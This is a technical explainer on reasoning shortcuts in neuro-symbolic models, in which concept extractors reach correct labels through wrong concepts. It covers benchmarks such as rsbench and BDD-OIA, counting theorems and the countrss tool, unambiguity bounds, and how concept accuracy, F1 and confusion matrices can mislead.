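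If the training data never show a pink ring and a grey sphere in the same scene, a model can report every grey sphere as a pink ring. Two grey spheres still match each other, and neither matches anything else in the training scenes. The error only changes the answer when a scene contains one of each, which the model wrongly calls a match. Users can test for this by reserving such scenes for the out-of-distribution split.

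The rule compares objects without naming any colour, so a model that consistently swaps red and blue still gets every label right. As in Kand-Logic, only a new rule that names a colour would reveal the swap. Bortolotti and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that, if training includes all the colours and shapes, the only remaining shortcuts assign one object's attributes to another.

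The size of the task is hard to establish because the rsbench paper gives ten shapes and ten colours in its main text but nine shapes and eight predefined colours in its description of the generator. The smaller public configuration, with three shapes and two colours, also has two materials and three object sizes, according to Xu. It also uses a different rule, under which two objects must match in colour, shape and material. An example configuration in the rsbench paper also requires the objects to be the same size.

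These versions differ in difficulty. With ten colours and ten shapes, a model has to distinguish 100 kinds of object, compared with 12 under the public configuration, because object size does not affect the label. Two objects with random attributes match with probability 1 in 100 in the larger version and 1 in 12 in the public one, although the generator balances positive and negative images afterwards.

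### Real traffic scenes

In the driving tasks, shortcuts arise because many different scenes call for the same action. BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images, has 21 concepts in three groups. Nine concepts, such as red lights and pedestrians, determine whether the car drives on or stops. Six determine whether it may turn left, and six whether it may turn right. A left turn requires at least one favourable concept, such as a left-turn lane or a green light for turning left. There must also be a lane on the left, and no obstacle or solid line on that side.

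A model can report every obstacle on the left as a solid line and still predict the right label, since either one forbids the turn. Xu analyzed the public program that BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA share and found that 812,250 of the 1,048,576 combinations of the 20 free concepts (77%) lead to the same label, "stop" with no turn allowed. When Xu excluded impossible scenes, the sets of combinations behind each label shrank by a factor of between 2.6 and 6.7, but each label was still compatible with many combinations.

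One concept, "follow", has no effect on the label. It stands for following the traffic ahead and appears in the rule for driving forward, which requires a green light, moving traffic or a clear road. But whenever the program does not order the car to stop, the road is clear, which is enough to satisfy the rule. Xu checked every combination and confirmed that changing "follow" never changes an action. A model can therefore predict the wrong value for "follow" in every image and still get every label right. Unlike "road clear", which can be worked out from other concepts, "follow" cannot be recovered from the rest of the record.

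BDD-OIA only partly meets the four needs. It has explicit rules and noisy concept annotations. Redundancy in the rules guarantees that some shortcuts exist, but counting them exactly requires assumptions that real photographs may violate. BDD-OIA has no generator and no out-of-distribution split, and the street scenes in its existing photographs can't be rearranged to create such a split.

Models may also receive considerable help before they start on the task. Marconato and colleagues (2024) used a pretrained object detector, fine-tuned on driving images, to turn each scene into 2,048 numbers, and trained on those instead of the raw images. Good concepts in this setting are therefore partly due to the detector.

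### From a label to a rendered scene

SDD-OIA replaces the photographs with rendered scenes and keeps the actions, the concepts and the default rules. Its generator starts with the actions, then chooses the concepts and the objects, and finally produces the image. It samples each combination of permitted actions with equal probability so that the labels are balanced. To produce the image, it places the objects on a grid that forms a crossroads and renders the view from the car with the 3D program Blender.

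This order lets the benchmark's makers control the first two causes of shortcuts, by changing the rules or choosing which concept combinations occur in training. If pedestrians only appeared at red lights, for example, training would do little to teach a model to tell the two apart. The generator also records the position of every object, so researchers can check whether a model has missed an object or confused it with another.

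SDD-OIA samples the concepts from the label, which can produce strange scenes. In one example from Bortolotti and colleagues, the car may drive forward or turn right, and the scene has a green light for turning left but no left lane. This does not affect the label, because the rules forbid a left turn without a left lane. But Xu excludes this combination as inconsistent when restricting the analysis to plausible scenes. A model trained on SDD-OIA may therefore learn from combinations that a real driver would never see.

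The out-of-distribution test uses the autonomous ambulance from the first example of a harmful shortcut. Bortolotti and colleagues add a variable for emergencies, during which alternative rules for stopping and turning replace the ordinary ones. A misprint in their paper's formula makes both sets of rules apply when there is no emergency, but the version on their poster matches the ambulance example.

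The test uses the same concepts as the training data and changes only the rule that determines the label from them. It exposes models that report pedestrians as red lights. It also exposes models that report red lights as pedestrians, because they will stop when they should go. All five kinds of model that Bortolotti and colleagues tested had lower label scores under the emergency rule than under the ordinary one.

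But a changed rule exposes a confusion between two concepts only if it treats them differently. If people and riders both still block the road in an emergency, a model that mistakes one for the other will pass the test. Another rule, such as one about giving riders more room, would be needed to expose that error. Accurate labels under one new rule are therefore weaker evidence that a model has learned the right concepts than a direct comparison with the concept annotations. However, the new rule shows the practical effect of an error, and developers can use it without concept annotations as long as they know the correct actions.

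### Moving the errors by changing the rule

In 2026, Xu used tasks from rsbench to test more directly whether the rule determines where concept errors go unnoticed. In one task, the label is the product of two digits. Most products come from only a few pairs of digits, but 19 of the 100 ordered pairs have the product 0. When one digit is 0, a model can misread the other as any digit and still get the label right.

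Xu trained models on the arithmetic tasks from ten random starting points per task. The models made 94 concept errors that left the label correct, all where the product was 0. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all such errors occurred with 7 instead.

Some of these errors are scattered mistakes that happen to leave the label correct, rather than reasoning shortcuts in the sense of a consistent concept map. A model that always classified 3 as 8 would also compute 1 × 3 as 8 and get that label wrong. To estimate how many errors are scattered, Xu simulated independent mistakes at each model's usual rate of confusion between digits. The simulation produced 6.2 errors with correct labels per model, while the actual models produced 9.4. Independent mistakes would therefore account for about two-thirds of the errors, and training seems to have contributed the rest.

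A second experiment used CLE4EVR's rule and attributes, but with synthetic inputs instead of rendered scenes. Twenty models made 20,223 concept errors that left the label correct. In every case, renaming values in a way the rule permits would turn the true concepts into the predicted ones. The rule's structure implies this result, because the rule only checks whether attributes match.

Both experiments have known concepts, explicit rules and ambiguities that Xu could work out in advance. Comparing predicted concepts with the true ones reveals errors, so neither experiment needs a further data split on which label predictions fail. Because its inputs are simplified, the second experiment tests the rule more than vision, and it cannot show whether a model would confuse the same objects when it has to find them in a cluttered scene.

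## Counting the possible shortcuts before training

Anyone who knows a task's rules and the concept combinations in its training data can check for shortcuts without training a model. They can go through the possible concept maps and keep those that always lead to the right label. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that the number of remaining maps equals the number of deterministic solutions, in which the extractor assigns a single combination of concepts to each input.

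### The counting theorem

Let β(g) be the label that the rules give for the concept combination g, and let 𝒜 be the set of concept maps α that the extractor can realise. The number of solutions is

Σ 𝟙{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support}, summed over every α in 𝒜.

The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The identity always meets the condition, so the count is at least 1. The number of shortcuts is the count minus 1.

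The proof relies on invertibility and determinism. With invertibility, exactly one map α describes each such extractor. With determinism, a model reaches the maximum likelihood only if it gives every training label probability 1. A map does this exactly when its output leads to the right label for every combination in the support.

### All the maps for two bits

The smallest useful example is exclusive or (XOR) with two bits, where the label is 1 if the bits differ. There are four combinations, and an unrestricted extractor can read each of them as any of the four, which makes 4⁴ = 256 maps. To get the labels right, the model must read 00 and 11 as either 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 as either 01 or 10. That leaves two options for each of the four combinations, so 2⁴ = 16 maps:

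| | 01→01, 10→10 | 01→10, 10→01 | both→01 | both→10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **00→00, 11→11** | intended solution | swaps the positions | merges 01 and 10 | merges 01 and 10 |
| **00→11, 11→00** | swaps the positions and flips both bits | flips both bits | merges 01 and 10 | merges 01 and 10 |
| **both→00** | merges 00 and 11 | merges 00 and 11 | keeps only the label | keeps only the label |
| **both→11** | merges 00 and 11 | merges 00 and 11 | keeps only the label | keeps only the label |

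Fifteen of the 16 are shortcuts. Three keep all four combinations distinct, and the other 12 lose information. In the bottom right corner, the concepts contain no information beyond the label.

The same reasoning gives a closed form for any rule, provided that the extractor is unrestricted and the training data contain every combination. If |C_y| combinations lead to the label y, the model can read each of them as any of the |C_y|, which it can do in |C_y| to the power |C_y| ways. Multiplying over the labels gives

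∏ |C_y|^|C_y|, over every label y.

For two-bit XOR this is 2² × 2² = 16. In the rsbench paper, Bortolotti and colleagues take the product over concept combinations instead of labels, so their printed formula includes each label's factor once for every combination that leads to it. For two-bit XOR, it gives (2²)⁴ = 256, which is the number of all maps, including those that get every label wrong, so the formula must be a misprint. The misprint does not affect their published counts, which come from a program.

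According to the correct formula, an unrestricted extractor has a single solution only if every label fits exactly one combination. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues prove more generally that if the rules give the same output for two different concept distributions, training on labels cannot determine which is correct. This version also covers extractors with uncertain concepts.

The count rises further when the training data omit some combinations. The model can map an omitted combination to any combination without lowering its likelihood, so each omitted combination contributes a factor equal to the total number of combinations. If the training data for two-bit XOR contain only 00, the count is 2 × 4³ = 128, or half of all possible maps.

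### Published counts for larger tasks

In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues count the possible shortcuts in their own tasks. They leave the largest counts as products, which the table gives as rounded numbers.

| Task | What the network reads together | Published count |
|---|---|---|
| Three-bit XOR | all three bits | 65,536 |
| Digit sum, all 100 pairs | both digits | about 5 × 10⁷⁸ |
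| MNAdd-EvenOdd | one digit at a time | 49 |
| Sums of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, 1 and 3 | one digit at a time | 2 |
| Products of the same three pairs | one digit at a time | 8 |
| BDD-OIA | each group of concepts | about 10⁹⁰³ |

The count for the digit sum is so large mainly because of the middle sums. For example, ten ordered pairs add up to 9, and a network that processes both digits together can map each of these pairs to any of the ten, which gives 10¹⁰ possible mappings for this sum alone.

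Some of the smaller counts need correcting. The count for MNAdd-EvenOdd should be 36, as calculated earlier. The counts for the three sums and the three products assume different sets of output digits. The shortcut for the sums reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4, so the model must be able to output 4. For the products, the model must read 0 correctly, but it can swap 1 and 3 and read 2 as any available digit. This gives 2 × 4 = 8 solutions if the model can output only the digits 0 to 3. The network in the experiments had ten outputs, which gives 2 solutions for the sums and 20 for the products.

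A model that has to predict both the sum and the product has only one solution. The shortcut that works for the sums reads 1 and 3 as 0 and 4, which gives a product of 0 instead of 3. More generally, Marconato and colleagues prove that when a model learns several tasks with the same concepts, only maps that satisfy the rules of every task remain.

They also adapt the closed form to other remedies. For three-bit XOR with an unrestricted extractor, four combinations lead to each label, and the counts are:

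- 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 with labels alone;
- 4³ × 4³ = 4,096 if annotators supply the concepts of one combination per label;
- 4! × 4! = 576 if the model must also be able to rebuild the input, so that no two combinations can merge;
- 3! × 3! = 36 with both measures.

On MNAdd-EvenOdd, annotating only the digits 4 and 9 reduces the count to 1, because the equations link all the even digits to 4 and all the odd digits to 9.

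The count for BDD-OIA treats the concepts for driving on or stopping, for turning left, and for turning right as three separate groups, and assumes that the training data contain every combination the rules allow. A network that predicts all 21 concepts from the whole scene could also mix the groups, so it would have more solutions.

### How countrss works

The closed form does not apply when the architecture restricts which maps the extractor can realise. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore wrote countrss, a program that turns the conditions on a map into one logical formula and counts its solutions.

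The program represents concept values as a list of zeros and ones, with one position for each possible value of each concept. With two bits, the combination 01 becomes (1, 0, 0, 1). The first two entries mean that the first bit is 0, and the last two mean that the second bit is 1. For k concepts with b values each, the list has k × b entries.

Two matrices describe a concept map. The large matrix, A, has a column for each true value and a row for each predicted value, and an entry of 1 means that the model reads that true value as that predicted value. The small matrix, O, has a column for each true concept and a row for each predicted concept, and it records which predicted concept depends on which true one. The program builds the formula in these steps:

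1. It makes the matrices agree. An entry of O is 1 exactly when the corresponding block of A contains at least one 1.
2. It requires exactly one 1 in every column of A, so that the model reads each true value in only one way. Two columns can have their 1 in the same row, in which case the model merges the two values.
3. It requires exactly one 1 in every column of O, so that each true concept affects only one predicted concept. Users can require the same of every row, so that each predicted concept also depends on only one true concept.
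4. For every combination in the support, it multiplies A by the encoded combination to obtain the prediction, and requires that the rules give this prediction the correct label.
5. It passes the whole formula to a model counter, a program that counts the assignments of true and false that satisfy a formula.

The map that flips both bits has a matrix A that turns (1, 0, 0, 1), which stands for 01, into (0, 1, 1, 0), which stands for 10. Both have an XOR of 1, so the map satisfies the label constraint for this combination. It also satisfies the constraint for the other three combinations, so it adds 1 to the count.

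Model counters can be exact or approximate, and Bortolotti and colleagues support both, with approximate counting for the more complex tasks. Checking whether a task has any shortcuts doesn't require a count. A solver can exclude the identity and search for any other solution, which is usually much easier than counting them all.

### The three-bit figures

Bortolotti and colleagues demonstrate countrss on three-bit XOR and on three-bit AND, where the label is 1 only if all three bits are 1. They publish these counts:

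| Training data | XOR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 24 | 6 |
| One example | 192 | 48 if its label is 1, 336 if its label is 0 |

The figures are small enough to derive by hand, and they match the setting in which each predicted bit depends on exactly one true bit and each true bit affects exactly one predicted bit. There are 3! = 6 ways to pair the true bits with the predicted ones. Within each pair, the model can read the bit correctly, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1, which gives 6 × 4³ = 384 candidate maps.

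With complete data, XOR rules out the constant readings, because changing any single bit changes the label. The model must therefore read each bit correctly or flip it, and it must flip an even number of bits, so either none or any two of the three. That gives four options, and 6 × 4 = 24.

AND is stricter. The model must read 111 as 111, so it has to read every 1 correctly. If it read a 0 as 1 in, say, the first position, it would read 011 as 111 and get the label wrong. So all three readings must be correct, which leaves only the six pairings.

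A single example constrains the model much less. Two of the four possible readings turn a given bit into 0 and the other two turn it into 1, so each of the eight possible predictions comes from 384 / 8 = 48 candidate maps. Under XOR, four of the eight predictions give the right label, so 4 × 48 = 192 maps remain. Under AND, a positive example fits only the prediction 111 and leaves 48 maps, while a negative example fits the other seven predictions and leaves 336.

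Bortolotti and colleagues call all these numbers counts of reasoning shortcuts, but each number includes the intended solution. XOR with complete data has 23 shortcuts and AND has five.

The counts for a single example also include duplicates. If a predicted bit is always 1, it makes no difference which true bit it is paired with, but countrss counts each pairing as a separate solution. The 384 candidate matrices therefore describe only 272 different maps. Without duplicates, the counts for one example would be 136 for XOR and 34 or 238 for AND. Removing duplicates does not change the counts for complete data, because none of those solutions has a constant bit.

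### How the architecture changes the answer

In all five shortcuts for AND, the model reads every bit correctly but puts the results in the wrong order. A model that receives each digit as a separate image, in a fixed order, cannot make this mistake. The number of shortcuts therefore depends on both the task and the extractor. The next table gives the number of solutions for four rules with complete training data.

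| Rule | Unrestricted extractor | One true concept per predicted concept, any order | A separate network for each position | One shared network for all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit XOR | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Three-bit XOR | 65,536 | 24 | 4 | 1 |
| Three-bit AND | 823,543 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of two digits | about 5 × 10⁷⁸ | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested the two extremes for three-bit XOR. They trained DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks until they had 30 models of each with near-optimal likelihood. Every model had a shortcut when the extractor was unrestricted, and none did when the same small layer processed each bit separately.

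Restricting the maps can also make the count too low if the real network doesn't satisfy the restriction. For the car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, allowing each predicted concept to depend on only one true concept leaves two solutions, the intended one and one that swaps pedestrians and red lights. This excludes the faulty extractor from the opening example, because its "red light" depends on both true concepts. A network that processes the whole scene can learn that extractor's mapping, and the unrestricted count of 1¹ × 3³ = 27 includes it. The stricter setting of countrss would therefore miss this shortcut, which is the best known in the field.

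### A condition for a shared network

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, found a simple test for when one shared network has to learn the right concepts. An input consists of M items, such as M digits, and the same classifier reads all of them. The test, which they call M-unambiguity, requires the rules to give M copies of a and M copies of b different labels, for any two different values a and b. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues calls this k-unambiguity.

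To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that the training data for two-bit XOR contain only images of 0, so every label is 0. A classifier that reads the images as 1 also predicts 0 every time, and training never corrects it. Wang and colleagues want a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution of images, including this one, so a rule that fails the test has no such guarantee.

The condition explains the last column of the table. Addition meets it because doubling different digits gives different sums. Parity meets it when the number of bits is odd because, for example, 000 and 111 have different labels. Parity doesn't meet it when the number of bits is even, because strings such as 00 and 11 have the same label, so the classifier can flip every bit.

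Wang and colleagues also prove that the condition is sufficient, but their proof assumes that the items in an input are drawn independently, so any digit in the data can occur M times in one input. The training pairs in MNAdd-EvenOdd were chosen by hand and include no pair of equal digits. The rule is still addition and the same network can still read every digit, yet the task has 36 solutions. The guarantee therefore does not apply to benchmarks that create shortcuts by leaving out combinations.

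### From label errors to concept errors

A count applies to models that get every training label right, while real models make some mistakes. Wang and colleagues bound the share of misread items, R, by the share of wrong labels, P. If the rule is M-unambiguous, then

R ≤ O(P^(1/M)) as P approaches 0.

The square root comes from a short calculation for two digits. There are 90 ways to mistake one digit for another. If a classifier reads a 3 as a 5 in a share e of all images, it reads two 3s as two 5s in a share e² of the pairs. It gets the sum wrong each time, because 3 + 3 and 5 + 5 differ. Adding up these cases over all 90 confusions gives P ≥ R²/90, or R ≤ √(90P). This guarantee is weak. Even if only one sum in 10,000 is wrong, the bound still allows the classifier to misread up to 9.5% of the digits.

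Addition also meets a stricter condition that Wang and colleagues call 1-unambiguity: there is a position in which any change to the value changes the label. The bound then improves to R ≤ O(P). For two digits, the sum is wrong whenever the classifier misreads exactly one of them, so P is at least 2R(1 − R). If 1% of the sums are wrong, the concept error is at most about 0.5%. (This inequality alone would also allow an error of 99.5% or more, but the previous one excludes it.)

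Multiplication is M-unambiguous but not 1-unambiguous, because 0 × 1 and 0 × 2 are equal. A shared network trained on all products therefore has no consistent shortcut, but it can misclassify a digit multiplied by 0 and still get the label right.

The difference also affects how much data a model needs. Wang and colleagues show that, under the weaker condition alone, the number of training examples sufficient to keep the concept error below ε grows with c^(2M−2)/ε^M, where c is the number of values per item. When both conditions hold, it grows with 1/ε. For two digits and an error of 1%, these terms are 1,000,000 and 100, before constants and logarithmic factors. Both results assume that some classifier in the family considered gets all the labels right.

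If a rule is not M-unambiguous, no bound is possible. For example, in two-bit XOR, a classifier that flips both bits gets every label right but every concept wrong.

### What a count leaves open

The count of about 10⁹⁰³ for BDD-OIA relies on the assumptions of invertibility and determinism, but Bortolotti and colleagues exclude the task from countrss because it doesn't meet them. The count shows how loose the rules are, but it isn't reliable for real photographs.

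The theorem also covers only deterministic solutions. Under the probabilistic methods, any mixture of two solutions also has the maximum likelihood, so a task with at least two solutions has infinitely many. Not every model can express these mixtures. For the input 01 in two-bit XOR, a model could give 01 and 10 a probability of one half each and still predict the label with certainty. DeepProbLog can't do this because it predicts each bit independently. If it gave both bits even odds, half of the probability would fall on 00 and 11, and each label would have a probability of one half.

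The size of the formula limits this count in practice. An input in Kand-Logic has nine figures, each with a shape and a colour, which gives 18 concepts with three possible values. The matrix A has 54 × 54 = 2,916 entries, and the formula needs one label constraint for every combination of concept values in the support. There are 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, possible combinations. A user can restrict the count to the few thousand combinations in the training set, but the solver still has to handle thousands of linked constraints. Bortolotti and colleagues list better scaling as future work.

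The count also doesn't predict which map a model will learn. In the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues, about 17% of the near-optimal models trained with the semantic loss on the unrestricted digit-sum task had no shortcut, even though the task has about 5 × 10⁷⁸ solutions and a model that picked one at random would almost never find the intended one. MNAdd-Half has only five shortcuts, but the models trained on it had about the same concept accuracy as a shortcut would.

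A model can still learn a shortcut when the count is 1. When Marconato and colleagues annotated the digits 4 and 9 in MNAdd-EvenOdd, only the intended map fitted both the labels and the annotations, yet Logic Tensor Networks reached a label F1 of 98.1% with a concept F1 of 0.2%. The researchers had given the annotations a weight of only 0.01 because larger weights interfered with learning the labels, and the networks learned a map that fitted the labels but not the annotations.

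## Concept accuracy, F1 and confusion matrices

A count of possible shortcuts shows which wrong concepts a model could learn. To find out which concepts it did learn, evaluators compare the trained model's concept predictions with the annotations in a test set. Several scores can summarise this comparison, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four scores for the same predictions

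Suppose there are n test inputs with k concepts each. For each concept, g is the recorded value and c the predicted one.

- Concept accuracy is the share of values that the model gets right: (1/nk) Σ 𝟙{c = g}, summed over every concept of every input.
- Macro F1 starts from a separate score for each value v, such as each digit: F1(v) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Here TP is the number of correct predictions of v, FP the number of wrong predictions of v, and FN the number of times the model missed v. Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores, so a rare value counts as much as a common one.
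- Mean per-concept F1 is for yes/no concepts. It takes the F1 score for "yes" alone, once per concept, and averages over the concepts.
- Exact match is the share of inputs for which all k concepts are right: (1/n) Σ 𝟙{c₁ = g₁ and … and c_k = g_k}, summed over the inputs.

Bortolotti and colleagues use macro F1 for MNAdd-EvenOdd and Kand-Logic, and mean per-concept F1 for the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA.

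The faulty driving model that reports every pedestrian as a red light shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the test set has 100 scenes, of which 25 contain only a red light, 10 only a pedestrian, 5 both and 60 neither.

| | Red light | Pedestrian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "yes" (TP) | 30 | 0 | |
| Wrong "yes" (FP) | 10 | 0 | |
| Missed "yes" (FN) | 0 | 15 | |
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |
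| Macro F1 over "yes" and "no" | 89% | 46% | 67% |
| F1 for "yes" | 86% | 0% | 43% |

Label accuracy is 100%. Exact match is 85%, because the model gets both concepts right in the 60 empty scenes and the 25 with only a red light. So the same model, which cannot detect pedestrians, has a concept score of 87.5%, 85%, 67% or 43%, depending on the metric.

When the rules are fixed and the recorded labels follow from the recorded concepts, a fully correct set of concepts always gives the correct label. Label accuracy minus exact match is then the share of inputs on which the model reaches the right label with at least one wrong concept. Here it is 15%, which is the share of scenes with a pedestrian.

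### Rare concepts and long lists of concepts

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare concepts. Suppose one of 21 concepts occurs in 2% of the images and the model never predicts it. Its accuracy on that concept is still 98%, and the average over all 21 concepts falls by only 0.1 points. The F1 score for that concept is zero, which lowers the mean F1 by 4.8 points.

Some published concept accuracies are hard to interpret. *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean concept accuracy of 58% for its DeepProbLog model on BDD-OIA. An extractor that always answered "no" would score higher if the concepts appear in fewer than 42% of images on average. Readers also cannot compare the 58% with the mean F1 scores that other researchers report for the same dataset.

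F1 can be undefined for rare concepts. If a concept never occurs in the test set and the model never predicts it, the formula gives 0/0. The software must then substitute a value, and choosing 1 instead of 0 raises an average over 21 concepts by the same 4.8 points.

Exact match is much stricter than the other scores when there are many concepts. If a model gets each of 21 concepts right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all of them right in only about 34% of images (0.95²¹). Real errors are seldom independent. With the same 95% accuracy on each concept, exact match can be as high as 95% if the errors all fall on the same images, or as low as zero if they are spread as widely as possible.

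Comparing concept accuracy with macro F1 can also help detect a model that predicts only a few of the possible concepts. In an experiment with MNMath, the benchmark's systems of equations, Bortolotti and colleagues measured a concept accuracy of 11% and a macro F1 of 3% for DeepProbLog. Random guessing among ten equally common digits would give about 10% on both. A model that reads every image as a 4 would also get 10% accuracy, but its macro F1 would be only about 2%, because the other nine digits score zero. DeepProbLog's low F1 therefore suggests that a few digits dominated its predictions.

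### Reading a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix shows which values the model mistakes for which others. Each row stands for a true value and each column for a predicted value. If each entry is divided by its row total, an entry of 0.8 in row 3 and column 5 means the model reads 80% of the 3s as 5s.

| Pattern | Appearance | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | large entries only where row and column agree | the model reads the values as intended |
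| Permuted | one large entry in every row and every column, some of them off the diagonal | the model keeps the values distinct but swaps their names |
| Merged | several rows have their large entry in the same column, and other columns are empty | the model has lost a distinction, and renaming cannot restore it |
| Diffuse | entries spread along each row | no single explanation |

A single confusion matrix can contain several patterns. In MNAdd-Half, a model with a shortcut classifies 0 and 1 correctly, so only those two rows lie on the diagonal, and the rows for 2, 3 and 4 do not. The concept accuracy of 43% does not show that two of the digits are reliable.

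One solution to MNAdd-EvenOdd merges digits by reading 0 to 9 as 1, 5, 3, 7, 5, 1, 5, 3, 7 and 5. All eight training sums come out right (4 + 8 becomes 5 + 7), but its confusion matrix has an empty diagonal and only four columns in use. DeepProbLog's actual matrix on this task looks similar, and Bortolotti and colleagues report that the model used roughly half of the available digits.

A diffuse matrix is the hardest to interpret. The model may not have learned the concepts, or it may be following a precise scheme that depends on context. For example, a network that sees both digits can read a 3 as 2 next to a 5, and as 0 next to a 4, and still get both sums right by reading the 5 as 6 and the 4 as 7. The row for 3 is then spread over several columns even though each prediction is confident. For an ordinary network without explicit concepts, the spread may come from the concept extraction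 method. Bortolotti and colleagues found a dense matrix for such a network on MNAdd-EvenOdd and warn that their extraction method can add noise.

With several yes/no concepts, evaluators have to decide what each row of the confusion matrix stands for. The rsbench software treats each combination of concept values as a binary number, so (0, 1, 1) becomes row 3. This keeps all the information, but BDD-OIA's 21 concepts allow more than two million combinations and its test set has only 4,572 images, so almost all rows would be empty.

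A separate matrix for each concept is easier to read but cannot show that one concept has taken the place of another. In the driving example, the matrix for "pedestrian" shows 15 misses and the matrix for "red light" shows 10 false alarms, but neither shows that these errors are related. To see this, evaluators have to cross-tabulate the true values of "pedestrian" with the predictions for "red light". All 15 scenes with a pedestrian then appear under "red light".

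### Eight ways to solve four-bit parity

The MNLogic experiment on four-bit parity shows how an average can mislead. DeepProbLog, with a separate network for each position, averaged 0.99 label accuracy and 0.51 concept accuracy over five runs.

For a yes/no concept, 0.51 looks like guessing. But a model that guessed the bits would also get half of the labels wrong. Since swapping 0 and 1 at an even number of positions preserves parity, eight solutions fit the labels:

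| Positions with 0 and 1 swapped | Number of solutions | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two | 6 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| All four | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Guessing, for comparison | | 50% | 50% | 6% |

Six of the eight solutions thus have the same concept accuracy as guessing, although they distinguish 0 from 1 perfectly at every position. A confusion matrix that pools the four positions doesn't show this, because all its entries are about one half if the two bits are equally common. Separate matrices would be diagonal for two positions and permuted for the other two.

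The standard deviation across the five runs is only 0.06, which suggests that all five were half-swapped. One perfect run and four runs at 0.5 would average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2. But exactly half-swapped solutions would score 0.50 with almost no spread, so the remaining variation must have some other source.

Five runs are too few to support Bortolotti and colleagues' conclusion from the 50% that the models have no inherent preference for one solution over another. The probability that all five runs would be half-swapped is (6/8)⁵, or 24%, if all eight solutions are equally likely, and 100% if training always leads to a half-swapped solution. Even a method that found the intended solution in 45% of its runs would miss it in all five about one time in 20.

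A better argument supports the same conclusion for DeepProbLog. Software normally draws the starting weights for the outputs "0" and "1" from the same distribution, so a starting point with the two outputs swapped at two positions is as likely as the original. Parity gives both starting points the same label probabilities, so training proceeds in parallel and ends in two solutions that differ by the same swap. By this argument, each of the eight solutions should turn up in one run out of eight on average, so most sets of five runs would not include the intended one.

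### Concept risk minus label risk

Yang and colleagues define the gap between labels and concepts as a single quantity, the shortcut risk. It is the model's expected loss on the true concepts minus its average loss on the training labels:

R = E[−ln p(true concepts | x)] − average of −ln p(correct label | x).

Marconato and colleagues' 2026 overview uses the expected label loss for the second term as well. The difference for a single input is then −ln p(true concepts | x, correct label), which measures how improbable the true concepts are under the model, given the correct label. The difference cannot be negative for models that, like DeepProbLog, sum the probabilities of all concept combinations consistent with the label, because the true combination is one of them.

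Take an image of a 3 next to an image of a 5, with the label 8, and three different extractors:

| Extractor | p(3 and 5) | p(sum is 8) | Concept loss | Label loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 each for 3 and 5, 0.1 each for 2 and 6 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 each for 2 and 6, 0.1 each for 3 and 5 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 4.61 | 0.20 | 4.41 |
| 0.1 for every digit | 0.01 | 0.09 | 4.61 | 2.41 | 2.20 |

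The extractor that favours 2 and 6 correctly receives a large shortcut risk. But the extractor that has learned nothing also has a positive risk, so a positive value alone does not establish a shortcut. The two extractors have the same concept loss, and only the label loss distinguishes them.

As the second extractor's probability for 2 and 6 approaches one, its label loss approaches zero and its concept loss grows without limit. Yang and colleagues prove that this can happen in any task where at least one label fits two combinations of concepts, provided the extractor can be any function of the input. Such an extractor can assign probability one to the wrong combination, which makes the label loss zero and the concept loss infinite. The theorem describes the worst case, which training may not reach.

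In their experiments, Yang and colleagues used concept accuracy in place of the risk, which they say cannot be computed directly. Accuracy is practical because one confident mistake cannot make the whole score infinite, but it treats a near miss and a confident error alike.

### Knowledge complexity

The same paper introduces knowledge complexity, D, which measures how tightly the rules constrain the concepts. D is the average number of concept combinations that conflict with a label, weighted by how often each label occurs. If there are C combinations in total, D reaches its maximum of C − 1 when every label rules out all but the correct combination. The theorem applies whenever D is below this maximum.

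Marconato and colleagues illustrate the measure with a driving task whose three yes/no concepts have eight possible combinations. Only one combination permits "go" (a green light, no red light and no pedestrian), so "go" conflicts with seven combinations and "stop" conflicts with one. If both labels are equally common, D is 4, below the maximum of 7.

Yang and colleagues also derive upper limits on the expected risk, for extractors that cannot be arbitrarily wrong. One limit assumes that the most probable combination is never more than η times as probable as the least probable. The expected risk is then at most

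½ ln(C − D) + ln η + ½ ln C.

Another assumes that prior training on annotated data keeps the probability of every wrong combination below a small number. In both cases, the first term shrinks as the rules become more specific. A finite training set adds terms that decrease with the square root of the number of examples.

Yang and colleagues tested whether more specific rules lead to better concepts by building six versions of the digit-sum task, each with 30,000 training examples but a different number of examples with hard labels. Concept accuracy fell from 34% on the version with the highest complexity to 9% on the one with the lowest for the semantic loss, and from 39% to 7% for Logic Tensor Networks. DeepProbLog fell from 23% to 3% but reached 53% on a version in between, which Yang and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Standard deviations were often above 20 points, so the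 results support the overall trend but not a precise relationship.

Complexity (D) also does not account for the extractor's architecture or the links between training examples. In the digit-sum task with all hundred pairs, a label fits 6.7 pairs on average, so D is 93.3. In MNAdd-EvenOdd, a label fits 8 pairs on average, so D is 92. Despite these similar values, a network that processes each digit separately has no shortcuts in the complete task and 35 in MNAdd-EvenOdd.

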